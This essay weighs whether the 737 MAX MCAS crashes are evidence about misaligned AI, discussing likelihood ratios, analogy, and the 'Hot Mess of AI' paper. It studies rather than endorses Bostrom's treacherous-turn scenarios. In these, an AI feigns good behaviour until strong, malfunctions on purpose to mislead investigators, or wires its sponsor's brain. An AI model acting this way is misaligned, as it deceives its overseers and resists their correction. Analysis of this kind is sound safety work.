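People who credit MCAS with a goal disagree about what the goal was. Press reports described it as preventing stalls. In the LessWrong argument, the goal was to keep the aircraft from crashing and also to make the MAX fly like older 737s. Safety researchers have described it as bringing the nose back to a normal range. The FAA certified MCAS for a function different from all of these, which was to make the control column heavy enough at high angles of attack to meet the rules.

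Each goal can be checked against what the software did. A system for preventing stalls should work when the aircraft is slow and near the ground with its flaps out, but MCAS was inactive with the flaps out. A system for keeping the nose in a normal range, or for avoiding a crash, should have stopped pushing the nose down once the aircraft was diving. The goals of matching the handling of older 737s and performing the certified function don't fit either. When the last command came on flight 610, the column already took at least as much force to pull as any rule required.

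MCAS's reset logic rules out the best remaining candidate for a goal, lowering the measured angle of attack. That goal would explain why the commands continued while the false reading stayed high, but during that time only the pilots' trimming could trigger another full command. If the crew had never touched the trim switches, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer once and stopped, with the reading still far too high. A system pursuing a lower reading would have had no reason to wait for the pilots to trim.

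Disagreement about a system's goal doesn't prove that it has none, since people often misread each other's motives. But further observation of a person usually narrows the possibilities, while further observation of MCAS rules them all out, including the official one. Boeing built MCAS to make the control column heavier, but the control law reflects that goal only in a threshold, a rate and a few conditions. If engineers disagreed in the same way about a model predictive controller, they could read the cost function in its code.

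## When an accident counts as evidence about a different kind of system

MCAS had no goal, so the two 737 MAX crashes could only be indirect evidence about machines that pursue the wrong goal, the way a drug's effect on mice is indirect evidence about its effect on people. People who cite the crashes as a warning about AI usually have several claims in mind, and the crashes support some much better than others.

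### What makes an observation evidence

In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a rule for comparing hypotheses, which Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, describes in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014). An observation supports a hypothesis over its rival if the observation is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the rival is. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on how terrible or memorable the observation was. If a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 9% of people who don't, a positive result has a ratio of 10 in favour of having the disease. A ratio below 1 favours the rival hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

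Some philosophers and statisticians would consider only the ratio. This view is called likelihoodism, and the statistician Richard Royall is one of its prominent defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who has also defended it, shows with an example why the ratio alone can't tell us what to believe. Suppose you hear a rumbling in the attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there makes the noise very probable, but you shouldn't believe it, because gremlins were very improbable to begin with.

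Mayo objects that a search through enough hypotheses will always find one that fits the data impressively. The claim that "MCAS wanted the nose down" is open to this objection, because anyone who reads the flight recorder data and then picks a goal to match the recorded commands is bound to get a good fit. The goal has to be tested against something that wasn't used to choose it, such as what MCAS would have done if the pilots had left the trim switches alone, and it fails that test.

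For anyone who is willing to start from a prior (the probability they gave the hypothesis beforehand), the ratio gives the size of the change:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1.

### Three claims and their ratios

People who cite the MAX crashes tend to run three claims together:

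- Designers of complex software miss dangerous conditions.
- Small faults can cause disasters in tightly linked systems, where trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in.
- A capable optimizer with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it against correction.

The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that something like the MAX crashes had a probability of 0.3 if designers often miss dangerous conditions, and 0.05 if they rarely do. The crashes would then multiply the odds that designers often miss such conditions by 6. Someone who started with a probability of 0.5 for that claim would end at about 0.86, someone who started at 0.1 would end at 0.4, and someone who started at 0.95 would end at 0.99. Most engineers were presumably already about as confident as the last person, so even strong evidence for the claim would have changed their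 views little.

The two crashes together justify multiplying by 6 only once. Both aircraft had the same control law, so once the first crash had exposed the oversight, the second added little evidence about it. The second crash, in Ethiopia, is better evidence about how well a written warning to pilots works in place of a repair.

The crashes also give some support to the claim about tightly linked systems, since a single bad vane on flight 610 caused trouble in several systems at once. Suppose the crashes had a probability of 0.2 if small faults in such systems often spread, and 0.1 if they rarely do. A prior of 0.5 then rises to 0.67. This likelihood ratio of 2 is lower than the one for the claim about designers, which seems right because one missing check can lead to a disaster even in a system where faults don't usually spread.

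The crashes were equally probable whether or not the claim about optimizers is true, because Boeing's control law would have issued the same commands in a world where every optimizer accepts correction as in a world where every optimizer resists it. If the crashes had a probability of 0.175 in one world, they had the same probability in the other. The ratio is 1, so the crashes should not change the probability anyone gives the claim.

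The claims may be connected, since designers may miss dangerous conditions more often in a world where optimizers resist correction, but the effect is small. Suppose the chance that designers often miss dangerous conditions is 0.6 if optimizers resist correction and 0.5 if they don't. The probability of the crashes is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 in the first case and 0.175 in the second. The ratio is 1.14, which raises a prior of 0.5 that optimizers resist correction to 0.53.

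The crashes matter more for AI as evidence about designers. A misaligned optimizer can do the harm people fear only if its designers first give it a wrong objective and it then pursues that objective against correction. Suppose designers leave a serious error in the objective with probability 0.8 if they often miss dangerous conditions and 0.4 if they rarely do. Raising the probability that designers often miss dangerous conditions from 0.5 to 0.86 then raises the probability of a wrong objective from 0.6 to 0.74.

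Suppose one person thinks that an optimizer with a wrong objective has a 30% chance of resisting correction, and another thinks 1%. After the crashes, the first person's estimate of the whole danger should rise from 18% to 22%, and the second's from 0.6% to 0.74%. Both estimates rise by about a quarter, but they still differ by a factor of thirty. No number of crashes by systems that follow fixed rules will settle the disagreement, because it is about what optimizers do when someone tries to correct them.

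### Which similarities matter

In his review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, a book on analogy, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. Highly capable AI is such a subject, so an argument from MCAS to a misaligned optimizer has to rely on the likeness between them for much of the support that data would otherwise provide.

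*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of argument by analogy: cigarettes and AI may both do more harm than good, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. The argument works only if cigarettes and AI are similar in the relevant ways, and theories of analogy are largely attempts to explain which similarities are relevant.

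Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an analogy is. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable, and textbooks still tell students that more similarities make a stronger analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's survey of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a case in which a close match doesn't support the conclusion at all. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

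A similarity can count against the conclusion. Someone might argue for life on Mars by pointing out that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so this closer resemblance doesn't make life on Mars more likely now than it was then.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that we look at causes instead. Her causal condition requires the features that the two cases share to be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature we want to infer in the other. She also required that no essential property or causal relation of the known case has been shown to be missing from the other. For example, nineteenth-century physicists modelled heat on a flowing fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, so the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard once they had discovered that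 heat isn't.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, thinks that both conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve ways, though he knew of no cause that connected those similarities with an attraction to points. Which differences are essential also depends on what the analogy is supposed to show. Bartha instead requires a clearly stated connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome, and no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding in the new case.

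English courts once applied a similar test. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle containing a dead snail, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. They did not extend it to the maker of a defective crane that injured a workman, because the workman could examine the crane and knew about its defects. The courts distinguished these cases by the chance to inspect, even though a crane seems at least as similar to a lift as a bottle of ginger beer is.

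The same approach can sort the features that MCAS does and doesn't share with a misaligned optimizer.

| Feature | MCAS | Misaligned optimizer | Part in the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a measurement that can differ from what people care about | Yes | Often | The false reading triggered the commands |
| Controls something powerful | Yes | If people connect it to something powerful | Made the commands dangerous |
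| Operators know little about how it works | Yes, before the first crash | Probably | Slowed the response |
| Acts again after a person corrects it | Yes | Yes, according to the claim | Moved the stabilizer further than the crews could counter |
| Compares possible actions by their expected results | No | Yes | None |
| Finds another route when someone blocks the first | No | Yes | None |
| Has an objective that differs from the intended one | No | Yes | None |
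| Does better by its own measure if a reading is false | No | If its score depends on the reading | None |

Acting again after a correction is the similarity that makes people think of AI, and it is the most misleading one in the table. MCAS acted again because of its reset logic, while an optimizer would do so because it calculated that acting again still scored better than stopping. Since the causes are different, MCAS's behavior is no evidence about whether an optimizer would persist. The analogy fails Bartha's test because MCAS didn't compare actions by their results, which is the feature that would make an optimizer persist.

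The test gives a different result for a more modest conclusion, that operators will be slow to stop a machine when they don't know how it works and several alarms are sounding. In the MAX crashes, the alarms and lack of information slowed the pilots' response. Operators of an AI system will also be people, and nothing about an optimizer would help them diagnose a problem faster. The crashes are therefore good evidence for this conclusion, even though MCAS had no goal.

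### What a single case can do

Readers often disagree about an accident's relevance because they have different ideas of why the writer is citing it. Sometimes the accident is only an illustration, which doesn't have to be typical or even real. A writer explaining how a machine can act on false information could use either MCAS or a made-up robot.

An accident can also prove that something is possible. The MAX crashes prove that an airliner can pass certification and carry passengers with a control law, MCAS, that can crash the plane when one sensor fails. One case is enough, however rare, but it has to be an example of the thing in question. The evolved programs in Robert Feldt's arresting-gear simulation prove that a search can find and exploit an error in its scoring, which MCAS can't prove because it didn't search for anything.

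Bartha draws a related distinction between arguing that a hypothesis is probable and arguing that it deserves investigation. Many arguments from analogy are meant to do only the second. The MAX crashes might reasonably lead someone to ask for the first time what would happen if a machine kept countering its operators on purpose, but they don't show how probable any answer is.

Estimating a frequency from accidents is much harder, because it requires knowing how often the same thing happened without an accident, or could have happened and didn't. Investigators examine crashes closely, but most harmless misfires leave little trace. Few people would have heard of the flight from Denpasar, for example, if the same aircraft had not crashed the next day.

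Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty function misfires on 1,000 flights and ten of them crash. Investigators study every crash but only one in a hundred of the harmless misfires. Their files would then contain ten crashes and about ten safe landings. Anyone who reads the files without knowing how the cases were selected will conclude that half of all misfires are fatal, when the true figure is 1%.

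Selection also weakens the ratio of 6 for the claim about designers. That number would make sense if someone had chosen the 737 MAX before it flew, but writers chose it because it crashed. If 200 automated functions are in service and designers leave a deadly oversight in 10% of such functions, at least one of the 200 almost certainly has one. If designers do so in only 1%, the chance that at least one has an oversight is still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A writer who looks for the worst case will therefore probably find one either way, so the ratio is only about 1.15, compared with 10 for a function chosen in advance.

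This problem weakens the details of an accident as evidence less than it weakens the fact that the accident happened. Investigators can trace how a false reading led to a command that put the plane into a dive, and that account stays true however the case came to their attention. The MAX crashes are therefore strongest as evidence of a mechanism, but that evidence applies only to systems that contain the same mechanism. An AI system that acts on one unchecked input could fail as MCAS did, whether or not it is also an optimizer.

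### How writers have used accidents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses such a case carefully in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). It is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within the same afternoon. A large seller had started a program to sell stock-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, and prices fell further. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. At the lowest point, about a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared.

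Bostrom calls the story of the Flash Crash a digression, noting that the programs were not especially intelligent and posed a fundamentally different threat from the one his book is about. He draws three lessons from it: simple parts can interact in unexpected ways, a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, and automation can also stop a disaster that moves too fast for people. Each lesson follows from what happened. The Flash Crash supports the first better than the MAX does, because no single program caused the collapse.

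The Flash Crash resembles an optimizer's failure in one way that the MAX crashes don't. The selling program helped create its own misleading input, because its sales added to the trading volume that it used as a sign of a healthy market. The program followed a rule to sell faster when volume rose. It was not rewarded for high volume, and it would not have tried another way to raise volume if the other traders had stopped trading. This distinguishes it from sensor tampering, in which a system falsifies a reading because the reading feeds its score.

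Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has compiled lists of AI failures going back to the 1950s and used them to predict more. The lists include the Flash Crash and a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983, and he generalizes from them that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. This is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to learn much from, because "eventually" means that even a system that has worked for thirty years doesn't count against it. The lists can't show how often systems fail, because they include only failures.

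There is some tension between the lists of AI failures and what Yampolskiy expects of more capable systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes an earlier statement that safety failures in narrow AI matter about as much as failures in cybersecurity, but that for artificial general intelligence "it is fundamentally different". The more different it is, the less we can learn about it from a list of narrow failures. Sorting the entries by mechanism would help. One entry from 1982 describes a program that was supposed to make discoveries but found a way to cheat instead, and it is better evidence for the claim about optimizers than all the false alarms and trading errors together.

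Williams and Yampolskiy's framework draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems where disturbances spread quickly (tight coupling) and the parts interact in ways operators can't follow (complex interactions). He distinguished these "normal" accidents from ordinary component failures, which operators can understand. The MAX crashes fall somewhere between the two. The crews of the first two flights had never heard of MCAS and faced confusing symptoms, as Perrow would expect, but the trouble began with an ordinary fault in one sensor.

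High reliability theory, the rival to Perrow's theory, starts from organizations that run dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents. Its supporters credit redundancy, constant training, a strong safety culture and the freedom of people on the spot to make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy follow earlier researchers who reconciled the two theories by considering how organizations change over time. In this account, a reliable organization gradually drifts away from its written procedures and grows complacent because of its good record, and then a sudden demand catches it unprepared. This seems plausible, but it makes a single accident poor evidence for either theory, since both now allow for one. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also needs a time scale, because an accident that would take a thousand years to happen is not a concern for a system that will run for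 forty.

Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. Eight involved some malicious intent, and the AI itself could be seen as the hostile party in only two of those. In one, computer opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, Wikipedia bots kept undoing each other's edits on behalf of their creators. The researchers conclude that most AI incidents are accidents "if these examples are representative". That qualification is necessary because this kind of database contains only incidents that people noticed and chose to report.

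However, they take the dangers of capable AI from AI safety research and add them as a separate part of the framework, rather than trying to derive them from normal accident theory. One of their historical examples shows why this is right. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began building adaptive controllers, which estimate the properties of the machine they control as they run. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. During the quiet period, the controller had received too little varied data to keep its estimates accurate, and the oscillation then supplied that data. Even a complete record of thermostat failures would not have included this kind of failure.

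Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make bolder use of past engineering in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare controlling a superintelligent AI with building space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and attackers search for inputs that the defenders overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI would combine these difficulties, and that humanity couldn't learn from its first serious failure because it wouldn't survive it.

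Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for each failure they cite, which makes their examples more useful than a list of disasters, because readers can check whether the reason also applies to AI. A space probe is beyond repair because it is millions of kilometres away. A superintelligence in a data centre would be beyond repair only if it prevented its engineers from changing it, or acted before they could. Lost probes show how badly things can go without a second attempt, but they are no evidence that an AI would prevent one. Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate arguments about what a superintelligence would want and do to support that claim, and a reader who rejects those arguments has no reason to be persuaded by the probes.

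In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared failures of deployed AI systems with five research problems named in an influential 2016 paper, including harmful side effects, reward hacking and robustness when conditions change. They found that those problems described some of the failures, but that explaining the rest required looking at the people and institutions around the systems. The MAX investigations also found causes of this kind, including gaps in a maintenance log and mistaken assumptions about pilots. Raji and Dobbe reason from deployed AI systems to other deployed AI systems, which is a much smaller step than reasoning from an airliner to a superintelligence. But their evidence covers only systems that people have already deployed, and a more capable optimizer could add new problems without removing the existing ones.

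*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) presents the 737 MAX and Tesla's Autopilot as demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A few paragraphs later, the paper correctly describes MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as a static rule-based system that was brittle in unusual cases. MCAS therefore can't be an example of goal misgeneralization, because it wasn't trained. Autopilot does contain trained networks, but Tallam's example is a car that mistakes a highway divider for an open lane, which is an error of perception. An example of goal misgeneralization would be a car that recognised the divider and drove skilfully to a place its owner didn't want to go.

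### The case for dropping the comparison

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* recommends Matthew Barnett's criticism of analogies about AI risk, most of which he thinks do more harm than good. He argues that they give the impression that someone has a detailed, credible model of how future AI will behave, when he thinks no such model exists. He also thinks people choose them for the feeling they evoke. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no reason in it to think misalignment is likely.

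Barnett prefers direct arguments about how AI systems work. If people use past cases to estimate a probability, he asks them to gather every relevant case, including those that don't support their conclusion. For automation, that would mean considering the 737 MAX alongside the many systems that have quietly prevented accidents, and the Flash Crash alongside the safeguard that ended it.

Some of Barnett's readers replied that he was relying on analogy too. He described his own expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and one commenter objected that this also compares the future with the recent past, while showing less of the reasoning. Others pointed out that people can argue endlessly over which cases belong in the set. These are fair points about forecasting in general, but they don't help the MAX analogy much, because its problem is more specific than vagueness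 or a biased choice of animal. The argument is about systems that, like a chimpanzee, have aims of their own and can find a way round a locked door, and MCAS is not that kind of system.

Some writers have looked for precedents among conquerors and companies, such as Cortés in Mexico and the East India Company, because these do pursue goals and try something else when people block them. But history books give far more space to the small forces that took over empires than to those that drowned on the way or died in the first battle, so the famous cases show that such takeovers can happen but are a poor guide to how often.

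In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They reject the view, which they attribute to utopians and doomsayers alike, that AI is "akin to a separate species" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think the right model for doing so is ordinary safety engineering, including monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may touch. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the big gap between a capable model and a useful product, which he and Kapoor expect society to take a long time to close. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, concludes from their view that laws written now to prevent catastrophes from artificial general intelligence would be premature and would probably aim at the wrong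 targets.

On this view the MAX crashes are much more instructive than science fiction, since they are failures of a normal technology. But electricity is an analogy too, and it has to pass the same test as MCAS. Fuses and insulation made electricity safe enough to live with partly because wiring doesn't look for a way around a fuse. The comparison holds if AI systems remain tools in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor intend, but there is a critical difference if some of them are capable optimizers with wrong objectives. Neither electricity nor the MAX can show which of these is true.

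The crashes count against one of the essay's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system which catastrophically misreads its instructions would ever reach a position to do much damage, because it would first have to prove reliable in less important work. MCAS had an easier path to controlling the stabilizer on passenger flights, through flight tests, a formal hazard assessment and certification in one of the most closely regulated industries. The people who assessed it shared the designers' assumptions about how pilots would react, so they missed the same condition the designers had missed. A company with a new AI system and a weaker regulator could make the same mistake, whether the system was an optimizer or a rule.

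## Whether failures change in kind as systems become more capable

Improving control automation usually makes it safer. Since Boeing redesigned MCAS, for example, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor should no longer put a 737 MAX into a dive. If AI systems fail mostly as MCAS did, a long run of falling accident rates would seem to be encouraging evidence about the safety of later, more capable systems. Nick Bostrom argues in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* that it may not be evidence about their safety at all.

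### How a good record could mislead

Bostrom makes the argument through a story, reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. AI systems gradually take over trains, cars and military vehicles, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame the software's errors of judgement, and engineers respond with smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from years of data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Then a research group builds a more general AI and tests it in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they raise its intelligence. They let it out, and it starts reshaping the world to suit a goal nobody wanted it to have.

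The argument has five premises:

1. The early accidents come from incompetence, such as misjudging a road or a target.
2. More capable systems make fewer of these errors, so accidents fall.
3. People take the fall as evidence about all later systems, including far more capable ones.
4. At some point a system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, and enough capability to get its way.
5. Until that point, the system behaves well.

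Accident records can test the first two premises, which are roughly right for a system whose job stays the same. The premises are less reliable when designers give better systems harder jobs. The 737 MAX had more automation than the 737 NG, and the added automation failed. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend much on a smooth decline in accidents, since his point is that even a perfectly smooth decline wouldn't justify the conclusion people draw from it.

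Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI's good behaviour ends, and he describes several ways it could happen. In one, the AI works out that people will stop it if it misbehaves while it is weak, so it cooperates until they no longer can. In another, the AI doesn't mind whether it survives, because it expects its makers to give the next system a similar goal. Such an AI might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that leads the engineers who examine the failure to trust their next design more. It would then be hard to learn about the AI by investigating the accident, because the accident would be part of the deception.

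In another version, the AI does not plot at first. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so its good record from this period is not faked. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. This version seems more plausible than the others because it requires only a slightly wrong objective and a growing list of available actions.

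### A model with two terms

Some invented numbers show how little the early record may contain. Let c be capability, counted in steps, and let the expected number of serious accidents in a year be

1000 / 2ᶜ + k × 4ᶜ.

The first term represents errors of incompetence, which halve with each step. The second represents harm from systems competently pursuing a wrong goal, which quadruples with each step. If every system has the right goal, k is 0. Otherwise, let k be 0.001.

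| Capability | Errors of incompetence | Pursuit of a wrong goal, if k = 0.001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.016 | 250 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 0.26 | 62.8 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 4.1 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 66 | 69 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,049 | 1,050 |

Suppose people have one year of data at each step from 0 to 4. At step 4 they should expect 62.5 accidents if k is 0 and about 62.8 if k is 0.001. A yearly count of that size varies by about eight through chance alone, so nobody could detect the extra quarter of an accident. The likelihood ratio between the two values of k, calculated from the whole record, would usually be within about 3% of 1. A statistician who fitted a curve to the data would find that accidents halve at each step and would forecast one accident a year at step 10, whereas the right forecast is about a thousand if k is 0.001.

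More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, but better investigation of the accidents might. If k is 0.001, there is about a 29% chance that at least one accident in those first five years came from a system pursuing a wrong goal. If investigators could recognize that case, it would show that k is above 0, which the accident totals couldn't do. Finding no such case would be mild evidence that k is 0, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. So early accidents can be evidence about the later danger if someone sorts them by mechanism instead of only tracking the trend in their number.

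If a system deliberately behaved well until it was strong enough to act, the second term would be exactly zero before that point, and no earlier accident would be of the kind the investigators were looking for.

### Evidence for the second term

A falling accident rate is therefore compatible with a large danger ahead, but that compatibility is no reason to think the danger exists. If a system would behave equally well in tests with good goals or bad ones, its good behaviour is not evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is 1), so any case for the danger needs separate evidence.

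Bostrom offers separate arguments that failures change in kind as systems become more capable. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give a very capable system reason to acquire resources that people need. Readers have to judge these as arguments about what optimizers would do.

Refusing to infer good goals from good behaviour has a drawback. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with a reply that some philosophers of religion make to the problem of evil. When critics say that some suffering appears to serve no purpose, these philosophers answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that the suffering really is pointless. Bostrom similarly holds that an AI which seems benevolent in every test may have plans its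 testers can't foresee. Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, thinks the consequences of this position may be so severe that they either discredit it or give people another reason to adopt it.

*Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as writing in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets very complicated. If he is right, a system with bad values would probably give itself away while it was still weak. This is a good reason to trust a record of good behaviour from systems too weak to keep up a pretence, but it is less reassuring about stronger ones. The argument also assumes that a deceptive system has to fake a whole set of human values. An AI that only had to pass its developer's tests might need to fake less.

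Today's language models are some evidence against the version of Bostrom's story in which every general AI plots from the beginning. People sometimes say the models have already refuted the story, since they have general abilities and mostly do what people ask, with no sign of biding their time. But this behavior has little bearing on the version with the sponsor, in which the AI does what people want until it finds a better way to reach a slightly different goal.

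### The hot mess proposal

A more direct approach is to study how AI models fail now and see which kind of failure grows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper presented at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. Their title refers to a theory proposed in 2023 by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, that as things become more intelligent, they become more of a "hot mess", and no single goal explains their behaviour well.

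The method is to run the same model on the same question many times. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Then

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error.

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. In the coding tasks, a program gets 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If a model passes a test in 7 runs out of 10, its average is 0.7, so bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and the incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7.

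The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. Hägele and colleagues gave them difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repair tasks, and questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple choice, they mainly used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

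Their clearest finding is that errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but incoherence was substantially higher with more reasoning.

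Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models. Averaging answers also reduced it. With o4-mini, the researchers collected 320 answers to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias did not change. An agent acting in the world can seldom use this method, because it can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

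The results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The Llama 3 models didn't show the same rise in inconsistency on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

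The paper also reports a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group considered more intelligent got lower coherence rankings from the second. The survey records only eleven people's impressions, so it seems to be weak support for a claim about superhuman machines.

### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

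Another experiment is more relevant to the dispute with Bostrom. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that is learning to be an optimizer gets the objective right before or after it gets good at optimizing. If it gets good at optimizing first, there may be a stage at which it skilfully pursues the wrong objective.

The researchers started with a mathematical function shaped like a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. An optimization program moved down the bowl in small steps of fixed length, from 20,000 random starting points. They then trained networks of different sizes, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step from its current position. Finally, they ran each network for 2,048 steps, feeding its predictions back in, and measured where it ended up relative to the bottom.

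Larger networks got closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues think this suggests that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, disputes this reading in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A small network that ends up far from the bottom has a large bias because it can't get there, not because it is inclined to go somewhere else. This objection seems largely right, because every training example led towards the correct point and no other objective fitted the examples equally well. The experiment therefore gave the networks little opportunity to become good at pursuing the wrong objective. A more informative experiment would train them on examples that fit two objectives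 equally well, then test them on cases where those objectives call for different behaviour.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that much recent progress in AI depends on regularities that researchers first measured in small systems and that held in large ones. He expects such measurements to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. That may be true when the small system contains what is being studied. It is less clear that the bowl, which contains optimization, also contains misalignment.

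### What the researchers conclude

Hägele and colleagues predict that as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents and less like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The blog post published with their paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

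They also give a theoretical reason. A language model moves through a huge space of possible states, and only a tiny share of the systems that could do so are optimizers of a fixed objective. RobertM, quoting an AI model, replied that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet companies have trained those successfully. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it was his point, since every useful property takes work to train in. But then the argument can't show that coherent optimization will be rarer than other useful properties, and AI companies are working hard on systems that can carry out long tasks.

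The paper is closer to Bostrom than its title suggests. The researchers divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was not meaningful in their own tasks, since science questions have right answers and unit tests have right results. Where the training objective is wrong, however, they worry that the second part would come to dominate as the model gets better at everything else. This part is much like the second term in the model above. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals, and their optimism is mainly about goals that nobody trained for.

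### What critics say about the measure

RobertM mainly objects that "incoherence" has a technical meaning in the paper and a much broader one in ordinary English. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is almost 1, though it makes hardly any errors. He asks why this number should reassure anyone who fears that a very capable system will pursue its own goals.

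His example is more ordinary than it looks, because on a single pass-or-fail test the incoherence always equals the share of runs that pass. If that share is p, the variance is p × (1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so the variance divided by the error is p. A model that always fails has an incoherence of 0, and a model that fails once in a hundred runs has an incoherence of 0.99. This may explain part of the result on size. If a smaller model always fails a hard test and a larger one passes it half the time, the larger model's incoherence is 0.5 instead of 0 simply because it does better. This doesn't obviously explain the finding about long reasoning, because the models generally did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest.

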